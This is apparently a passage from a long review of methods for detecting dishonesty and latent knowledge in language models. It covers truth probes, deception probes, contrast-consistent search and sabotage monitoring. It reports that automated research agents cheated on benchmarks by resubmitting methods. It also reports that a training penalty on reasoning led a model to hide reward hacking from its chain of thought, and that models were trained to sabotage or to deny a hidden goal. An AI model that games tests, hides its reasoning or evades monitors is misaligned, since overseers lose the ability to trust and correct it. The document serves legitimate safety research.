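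The test included questions that an outside evaluator would have struggled to answer, though fewer than the paper suggests. The paper describes the exploits as invisible to external observers, but ordinary Llama flagged almost half of the exploiting answers without knowing about the invented flaws, so some of those answers evidently looked odd. The persona's advantage on the rest is better evidence that it used knowledge the test model had been hiding. The written reviews support this, because they often named the specific flaw. When the researchers switched on the persona in an empty conversation and asked it about itself, it often listed several of the flaws.

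It is less clear that the persona reports why the model wrote a given answer. The test model's weights contain information about all the invented flaws, so the persona might simply recognise one when it rereads the text. The last row of the table is some evidence for this. When the adapter was on only for the review, the persona read exactly the activations the model had produced while answering, but it did worse. Dietz and colleagues suggest instead that the persona did worse because an adapter active throughout can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour as it rereads the answer.

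The persona generalised well to most faults it had not trained on, but it was very bad at noticing made-up statistics unless its training had covered them. A model that flatters a user or exploits a reward may represent what it is doing, but it may invent a number without representing the number as false, which would leave the persona no latent knowledge to report. An automated attacker that targeted the persona directly could also get a harmful answer past it after about four attempts on average.

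### Automated researchers and measurable dishonesty

A benchmark with known answers doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, which they defined as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results.

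For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model was honest on 40% of the questions before training and 70% afterwards, it closed half of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on those benchmarks. Uneven progress lowers this mean. For example, closed shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of only 0.3. If a method doesn't improve one of the benchmarks at all, its overall score is zero.

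The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. Methods that the agents developed against only one did not generalise, so a model can evidently do well on one test without becoming more honest in general.

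Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents outscored the best human idea after about 10 hours for deception and 7 for sycophancy. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 or more attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat this as a direct comparison.

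In most of the methods, the small model trained on answers it had written itself, and the rules barred the agents from supplying answers from a stronger model. This suggests that the small models could already answer more honestly than they usually did. The approach also showed promise on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training it on data prepared by Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap across all ten faults in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

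The evaluator could check every question in the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because existing tests can measure them, and contrasted them with eliciting latent knowledge, which they considered hard to supervise. Even with clear measurements, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. The danger seems greatest when people have to judge the agents' work without a reliable test.

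### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If a model plans to take a shortcut, its reasoning may show this, which makes the reasoning useful for detecting dishonesty. Developers may also be tempted to penalise the model for what its reasoning reveals.

In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking is earning reward through shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks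 that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The number not mentioned in the model's reasoning would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have found fewer hacks, even though the model was cheating more.

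In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google could count the silent hacks only because the solutions contained evidence of them. Both checks would have missed a shortcut that left no such evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

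Reading a model's activations instead of its words would not by itself avoid this problem, because using a lie detector as a training reward still trains the model to satisfy an evaluator.

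## Probes trained on labelled true and false statements

Developers can avoid that pressure by keeping the lie detector out of training and using it only to check a finished model. A probe suits this job because it reads activations without changing the model's weights. The simplest truth probes are trained on statements that people have labelled true or false.

### Fitting a probe

Researchers run each labelled statement through the model and record the activations at one layer. They usually record them at the end of the statement, because a language model passes information only from earlier words to later ones. Each statement then has its own list of numbers, $h$. Subtracting the average list for false statements from the average list for true ones gives a truth direction, $\theta$:

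$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along this direction. To calculate the score, $\theta \cdot h$, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in $\theta$ and adds up the results. A natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but an invented example with two is enough to show the method:

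| Statement | Label | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya | True | (2, 5) | 24 |
| The atomic number of hydrogen is 1 | True | (4, 3) | 20 |
| Rome is the name of a country | False | (0, 1) | 4 |
| The atomic number of hydrogen is 34 | False | (2, −1) | 0 |

The true statements average (3, 4) and the false ones (1, 0), so $\theta$ is (2, 4). The halfway point, (2, 2), scores 12. A new statement with activations (3, 3) scores 18, so the probe classifies it as true.

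Logistic regression is the main alternative. It looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the following probabilities fit the labels best:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights also define a direction, usually slightly different from the earlier one. Here, $w = (0.5, 1)$ and $b = -3$ give the same direction and cut-off as before, and the probe assigns the new statement an 82% probability of being true.

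### Truth directions in 2023

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a program that learns to predict text would represent truth because doing so helps with prediction. For example, a correction is more likely to follow a statement that the Sun orbits the Earth than a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun.

They also explained that a model could write a false statement while internally representing it as false, because it produces one word at a time and cannot take any back. Given the words "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. A probe could correctly flag this sentence as false even if the model was not lying.

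To test their idea, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a table, such as another element's atomic number. They trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one subject. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. When they asked one of the models directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it was right only about 54% of the time. Its activations therefore contained information missing from its answers, though current models are much better at answering such questions.

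Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network, so their result did not show that truth lies along a single direction. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gave better evidence for this. They found that, in sufficiently large models, true and false statements separated along a line and probes fitted to one dataset worked on others. One of them later reported, in the discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise*, that the probes generalised better as the Llama 2 models grew from 7 to 70 billion weights.

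Marks and Tegmark also found that changing a model's activations along the truth direction could make it treat false statements as true, and the reverse. This causal evidence that the model uses the direction is stronger than probe accuracy alone.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues applied a similar idea to a wider range of concepts, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They compared a model's activations under contrasting instructions, such as to act as an honest or a dishonest person. In some cases, they could then change the model's behaviour by moving its activations along the direction this comparison produced.

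In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li and colleagues used probes to choose a small number of places in the network and pushed the activations there in the truthful direction while the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the push raised the truthfulness of the chatbot Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%.

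These interventions show that shifting a model's activations along a truth direction can change its answers, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes. To test that, researchers have to remove the direction and see whether the answers change.

### The failure on negated statements

Anyone who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun also knows that "the Earth doesn't orbit the Sun" is false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model and tested them on negated statements. The ranges below cover probes at three layers:

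| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after further training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The further training included the ordinary version of every test statement, along with negated statements on the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training data.

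The invented example shows how such a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose the first activation tracks truth, averaging 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The second tracks whether the words usually go together, averaging 4 if they do and 0 if they don't. In ordinary statements, the two activations are high or low together. But "the Earth doesn't orbit the Sun" has activations (1, 4) and scores 18, so the probe classifies it as true. "The Earth doesn't orbit Mars" has activations (3, 0) and scores 6, so the probe classifies it as false.

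If the training set has equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, the averages become (3, 2) and (1, 2). The truth direction is then (2, 0), which gives the second activation no weight and classifies all four kinds of statement correctly. If only 3% of the statements are negated, the direction is (2, 3.76) and both mistakes remain. This may partly explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's further training helped so little, since for the test on scientific facts they added 550 negated statements to more than 16,000 ordinary ones.

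A later paper, *Truth is universal*, found a similar arrangement in real models. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general, while another reverses when a statement is negated. A classifier that uses both directions correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies. The failure on negated statements was therefore at least partly due to the training data.

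Features other than negation can also mislead a probe. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used a probe that almost perfectly distinguished models trained to answer wrongly from models trained to answer correctly, but it performed near chance when the questions were reworded.

### What would make a representation a belief

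Levinstein and Herrmann rejected the argument that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text. Tracking the truth can help a system achieve some other goal, so they considered whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question. It is also hard to test, because a model asked about its beliefs gives whatever answer its training made most likely, and that answer may have little to do with its internal state. Rewording the question doesn't solve this, because the model can respond to the new wording too. Economists have a similar problem when people in an experiment take the wording of a question as a hint.

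Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions that a representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. It should be accurate about things the model could be expected to know. It should be coherent, work in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Coherence includes the ordinary rule for probabilities:

$$P(S) + P(\text{not } S) = 1$$

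The probabilities a probe gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.9 to both "the Earth orbits the Sun" and its negation breaks this rule, since the probabilities add up to 1.8.

High accuracy on a test set satisfies only the first condition. Tests on new topics give evidence about whether the representation works the same way across subjects, and interventions give evidence about whether the model uses it. A probe can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so checking each condition is more informative than reporting a single accuracy figure.

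*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) raises a different objection, adapting a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can fully capture truth. Take the sentence "This probe classifies this sentence as false". If the probe classifies it as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe classifies it as true, the sentence is false, so no probe can be right about every sentence. This is much less of a problem for ordinary factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still in a room.

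### Human labels and ARC's problem

Human labels are a more serious problem. People can label a statement correctly only if they know whether it is true, so the statements labelled true in the training data are also the ones people believe. The probe may learn to detect either truth or human belief.

In the invented example, let the second activation track whether a person would believe the statement. If every label is correct, the training data is the same as before and $\theta$ is still (2, 4). Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake. "The diamond is in the room" is then false but believable, with activations (1, 4), and the probe classifies it as true. Researchers could fix the negation problem by adding negated statements, but they cannot add examples of undetectable tampering because nobody can label them.

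Unlike ARC's human simulator, a linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would conclude from a video, so it can track human belief only if the model already represents that belief in a form the probe can read. This limit is useful, but a model trained on human writing is likely to represent what people believe.

Researchers could test a probe on common misconceptions, which most people believe but experts know are false. This test would rule out a probe that follows popular opinion, but one that follows expert opinion would pass and still be wrong where the experts are. ARC met the same difficulty when its operator labelled her own tricks.

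Researchers can also derive the labels partly from the model's own answers. Anthropic does this by comparing answers given with and without pressure, as the MASK benchmark did, and has GPT-5 check the contradictions. But a human simulator would give the same believable answer both times, so the comparison would not expose it. Contrast-consistent search fits a probe for truth to the model's activations without using labels.

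### Probes for an intention to deceive

A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, and most false statements are not meant to mislead. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore looked for signs of intent to deceive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, they trained one probe on Zou and colleagues' contrasting instructions and another on simple role-playing scenarios.

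For the first probe, the researchers told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and gave it the same statement to complete under each instruction, such as one about the blue whale. They left out the activations for the last five tokens (words or parts of words), which might have revealed whether the statement was true. They labelled each example by the instruction the model was given, so the label is correct whether or not anyone knows the facts.

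The probes were tested on Llama 3.3 in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction-based probe had AUROCs above 0.96. But the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and in later tests such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

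Another result suggests that the probe may react partly to the subject of deception. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reports much lower scores on ordinary chatbot replies unrelated to deception. A deception detector should give such replies low scores, but a detector of conversations about lying or wrongdoing would too.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, to find out which choices mattered. The wording of the contrasting instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the training statements each explained less than 3%. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared probes on ten datasets:

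| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single replacement for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best matching probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

On one set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374, worse than random guessing. Instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that an organisation should choose a probe for the kind of deception that worries it most, instead of looking for a universal detector.

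The last figure in the table is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each matching probe after seeing how all the probes did on that dataset. Tests on synthetic data suggested that similar gains are possible when the kind of deception is known beforehand, but an auditor often won't know it. The activations do seem to contain the information, since probes trained on part of a dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases, but it is hard to find without examples of the kind of deception being tested.

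### FIBS and larger training sets

Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tried to build a general detector with far more varied data. Their FIBS dataset, released in October 2026, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most transcripts, a follow-up question asks the model whether its previous answer was accurate, and the model replies either honestly or dishonestly. The label depends mainly on whether the reply contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so people can assign it without knowing what the model believes, as long as any contradiction is visible.

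They compared linear probes with more complex ones, including a small neural network that reads activations across many layers and words. To score a transcript, they added a question such as whether the model responded truthfully, supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn, and subtracted the probe's score for "no" from its score for "yes". If "yes" scores 0.8 for falsehood and "no" scores 0.3, the difference is 0.5. Subtracting removes anything the rest of the conversation adds equally to both scores.

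The main test was detecting sabotage by AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave some agents an extra task the user had not asked for. On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On a second set, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

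The AUROCs were close, but the probes had a larger advantage when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a leading text monitor did. The probes also cost much less to run.

Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data tested. The choice of probe usually mattered less than the amount of data. On most of the larger models, simple linear probes scored within 0.05 of more complicated ones, although on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 compared with 0.98.

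These results are impressive for probes that had not trained on the scenarios. But the agents were following instructions to carry out the extra task, so the test did not measure whether probes catch sabotage that a model chooses on its own. The researchers also set the 1% threshold using the test data. On the long BashArena tasks, they had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms. This somewhat supports Natarajan and colleagues' advice, since even a general probe worked better when the question named the kind of wrongdoing.

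Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. They questioned models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive subjects, because some of these models make false statements that match the government's position. A judge from another developer labelled the answers. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

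In another test, they kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. For the larger models, the best probe could tell almost perfectly whether the model had abandoned its own answer, but so could a simpler method that asked the model whether it had done so and compared the probabilities of admitting and denying it. Access to activations therefore added little in this test. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found that activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie, and the FIBS probes improved on some of those results.

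FIBS consists mostly of simple, artificial conversations, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain written reasoning. In November 2026, FAR.AI announced *SynthDeception*, a dataset of more realistic tasks for agents in many fields. Researchers can use it to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as models grow. The whole dataset is synthetic, so a probe could still learn patterns specific to the system that generated the data.

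### When the model plays a part

Language models can adopt a persona, and the persona may believe things that the model otherwise treats as false. A truth probe can distinguish role-play from the model's own beliefs if its output doesn't change with the persona, but if its output shifts to match the persona's beliefs, it may miss falsehoods that the persona believes.

Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested several ways of giving a model a persona. MATS, a research training programme, reports that prompts, examples and ordinary training on a persona's answers changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented truth. Training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples misbehaves much more widely, produced a large shift. The milder methods still had a slight effect. Truth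 scores fell less for falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed than for other falsehoods on the same topics, according to *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post on the same experiments.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026), Ghosh asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes also shifted towards "true".

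Ghosh next removed the truth direction, which is the test that earlier steering experiments had left open. If $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the usual way to do this is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and activations (5, 0), the component along $u$ is 3, and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4). A probe that uses only this direction then gives every statement a score of zero.

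Removing the truth direction reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the models had been using that direction to give the scholar's answers, most of the effect should have disappeared. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods called true by 60 percentage points, removing the direction would reduce that increase by at most about 8 points. Ghosh also tried a probe placed where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

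In this setting, the truth direction mostly fails Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a belief should guide what the model does, and the probe may not be detecting latent knowledge. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models could also represent the same information elsewhere, and removing one copy would then change little.

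The disagreement about how much personas affect truth probes may come from differences in the models, personas or probes. An auditor still has to consider which persona is active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of its denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. With free users, the model behaved normally and perhaps had no such goal to hide.

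## Finding truth in activations without labels

A probe trained on human labels can learn what people believe instead of what is true, because beliefs match the labels better wherever people are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this built-in bias towards human error by using no labels.

Collin Burns saw another advantage in avoiding human feedback. A method that relies on feedback may work on current models but fail on a model that knows more than its evaluators. For a method without feedback, there is no fundamental difference between questions people can answer and questions they can't, so success on the first kind is some evidence that it will work on the second. Burns and colleagues also avoided using the model's own answers, because a model trained on human writing mostly predicts what people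 would say.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no. Researchers answer each question both ways, so "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. One text is true and the other is false, but the researchers don't label them.

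The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, $\mu^+$, from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+ \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

In the invented example below, the first activation tracks truth and the second tracks the last word. The "Yes" texts average (2, 5) and the "No" texts (2, 1).

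| Text | Activations | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |

The second activation is now zero everywhere, so a probe can only use the first.

A linear probe then turns each text's activations into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

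$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to zero.

| $p^+$, $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$ | $0.2^2 = 0.04$ | 0.05 |
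| 0.5, 0.5 | $(0.5 - 0.5)^2 = 0$ | $0.5^2 = 0.25$ | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | $(0 - 1)^2 = 1$ | $0^2 = 0$ | 1 |

Both terms are necessary because a probe could achieve a perfect loss on consistency alone by giving 0.5 to everything, or on confidence alone by giving 0 to everything.

The final score is the average of the two estimates that the answer is yes:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

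For the pair (0.9, 0.2), this is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$, so the answer is yes.

The loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", because a probe that gives (0.2, 0.9) has the same loss as one that gives (0.9, 0.2). Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. This uses a little information from the labels, and it means that the reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They described a way to determine which scoring is correct without labels in principle, but did not use it for their main results.

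### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and choosing the right ending for a story. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, or asking the model directly without giving it examples. The averages below leave out one model that had already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
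|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting, adjusted so that the two answers are equally common | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Direction along which the paired activations differ most | 70.1% |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and a probe trained on labels. Just matching zero-shot prompting would have been notable, since it wasn't obvious beforehand that a method using only unlabelled activations could beat chance. Its accuracy also varied only about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of zero-shot prompting. CCS probes fitted to one dataset usually worked on others, so they had probably not just learned a quirk of a single task.

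The experiment closest to the original goal used misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would continue the pattern even if it knew the right answer. Most of the models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The test with wrongly answered questions in the prompt is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect. The unusual prompt may have confused the model instead of persuading it to answer falsely. CCS also kept its accuracy only with activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. With activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

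### Burns's plan to find the model's own belief

Burns cautioned that the results did not show that current models have beliefs in a strong sense, or that future models will represent truth in a simple way when no person knows the answer. Nobody had used CCS to recover superhuman knowledge or to catch a model that was actively deceiving people. The results also did not distinguish what a model believes from what a person would say. Burns guessed that current models might represent only what a person would say, and that models that knew more than people would have a separate feature for their own view.

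Burns planned to tell the two apart by listing every "truth-like" feature and then choosing among them. Researchers would find one direction with a low CCS loss, then another low-loss direction uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the list was complete. He expected a short list, because working out what, say, Bill Gates would think about a random question is rarely useful to a model. Choosing among eight candidates takes only three bits of information, and even 1,024 would take only ten.

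Questions that no human can answer might supply some of those bits. On such questions, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should be confident if the model knows the answer. Burns estimated a chance of about 75–80% that superhuman models would represent truth in a usable way, perhaps after small changes to their prompts or training.

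One reader objected that the list could be astronomically long. Suppose a model stores ten unrelated facts along ten separate directions. A probe can read each fact correctly or in reverse, and every combination still gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. So $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ probes pass the test, but only one is right about all ten facts. With hundreds of facts, there would be too many probes to list. Another reader replied that a network has a limited number of weights and so can compute only a limited number of features. But CCS doesn't check whether the network uses the direction it finds, so a small number of real features would not by itself keep the list short.

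Another objection was that the absence of labels mattered less than Burns thought. A labelled probe with a penalty on complexity should also find truth if the model represents it very simply, and neither the probe nor Burns's method is likely to work if the representation is complicated.

### A proof that any feature will do

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. CCS was supposed to work because few features other than truth would be consistent across a statement and its negation.

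Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

$$p^+ = h \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

Putting these values into the two terms of the loss gives

$$\text{consistency: } \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$$
$$\text{confidence: } \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

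The confidence term is zero because one of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always zero. The final score is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + 1 - (1 - h)] = h$, so the probe answers "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of letters. It has the lowest possible loss, as does a probe that answers every question correctly.

Real probes give probabilities between 0 and 1, and a second theorem covers these. For any chosen set of questions, both of a probe's probabilities $p$ can be replaced with $1 - p$. The pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), which reverses the answer. The consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetrical version that squares the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. The smallest is 0.1 for both pairs, which adds 0.01 and makes the total loss 0.02 before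 and after. Choosing which answers to reverse can therefore turn any probe into a probe for any other property without changing its loss.

The theorems don't show that these probes can be linear or that training will find them. For example, a network is unlikely to have a direction for whether a text has an even number of letters. But the theorems do show that when CCS finds truth, it does so because of which features are prominent in the activations, not because of the loss.

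### A random word and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research next tested whether probes would, in practice, learn features other than the intended one. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The probes were meant to learn whether each review was positive or negative, and with ordinary prompts they did this well.

The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had learned to identify the added word perfectly, and two standard clustering methods usually did the same. Because both texts in a pair ended with the same word, the probe had to combine it with the answer, for example by giving a high score to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". A probe trained on correct labels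 still worked, so the model still represented the reviews' sentiment.

The next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everybody copied, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. A smaller model trained to follow instructions showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

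In a third experiment, the prompt included examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic but refused to call anything a company because she disliked capitalism. It never gave her opinion on the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while staying accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. The clustering methods mostly gave the right answers, and the instruction-trained model was accurate throughout, so the effect was much less general.

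Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, a probe may have detected only whether the final answer matched the word in her opinion. Such a probe would still have failed to find the truth, but it would be weaker evidence that the model represented another person's beliefs.

They also found that CCS usually agreed with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most and does not use consistency. Scott Emmons had already noticed in Burns and colleagues' results that PCA did almost as well as CCS. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from pairing each question with both answers, and very little from its special loss function. A later reviewer agreed and no longer considered CCS very promising, but still credited Burns with showing that simple methods could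 often find something close to truth without labels.

### The human simulator as a feature

Suppose a language model represents what a typical person would say about each question. Someone who thinks the answer is "yes" also thinks "no" is wrong, so this representation is consistent and often confident, and a probe for it can achieve a very low CCS loss.

This is ARC's human simulator in another form. In the thought experiment, training might build the simulator as a reporter on top of the predictor, whereas here the predictor may already contain it as a feature, and the probe only has to find that feature's direction.

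Dropping the labels still removes one of the human simulator's advantages, because CCS can't penalise the direct translator for disagreeing with a wrong label. But this only makes the two fit equally well, as ARC found they do when the labels are perfect. CCS then finds the more prominent feature, which could well be human belief in a model trained on human writing.

More consistency rules would probably not separate what the model believes from what it represents other people as believing, because people's beliefs are mostly consistent too. Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to also affect future methods. They doubted that Burns's list of candidate features would be short, since representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Burns's test with unanswerable questions could rule out a feature that represents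 cautious human opinion, but not one that represents the opinion of somebody who is confident and wrong.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before searching for truth. It groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately. If one group contains the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, subtracting each group's averages removes the effect of the added word, just as the original normalisation removes the effect of "Yes" and "No". This could work when a distraction divides the data into clear groups, but it doesn't provide a general way to tell which remaining feature is truth.

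### Labels that predict one another

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen worked with Burns and others at Anthropic on a different approach, internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM has a model label a dataset and then trains the model on its own labels (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). It uses the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, which Burns had avoided in CCS, and doesn't read activations.

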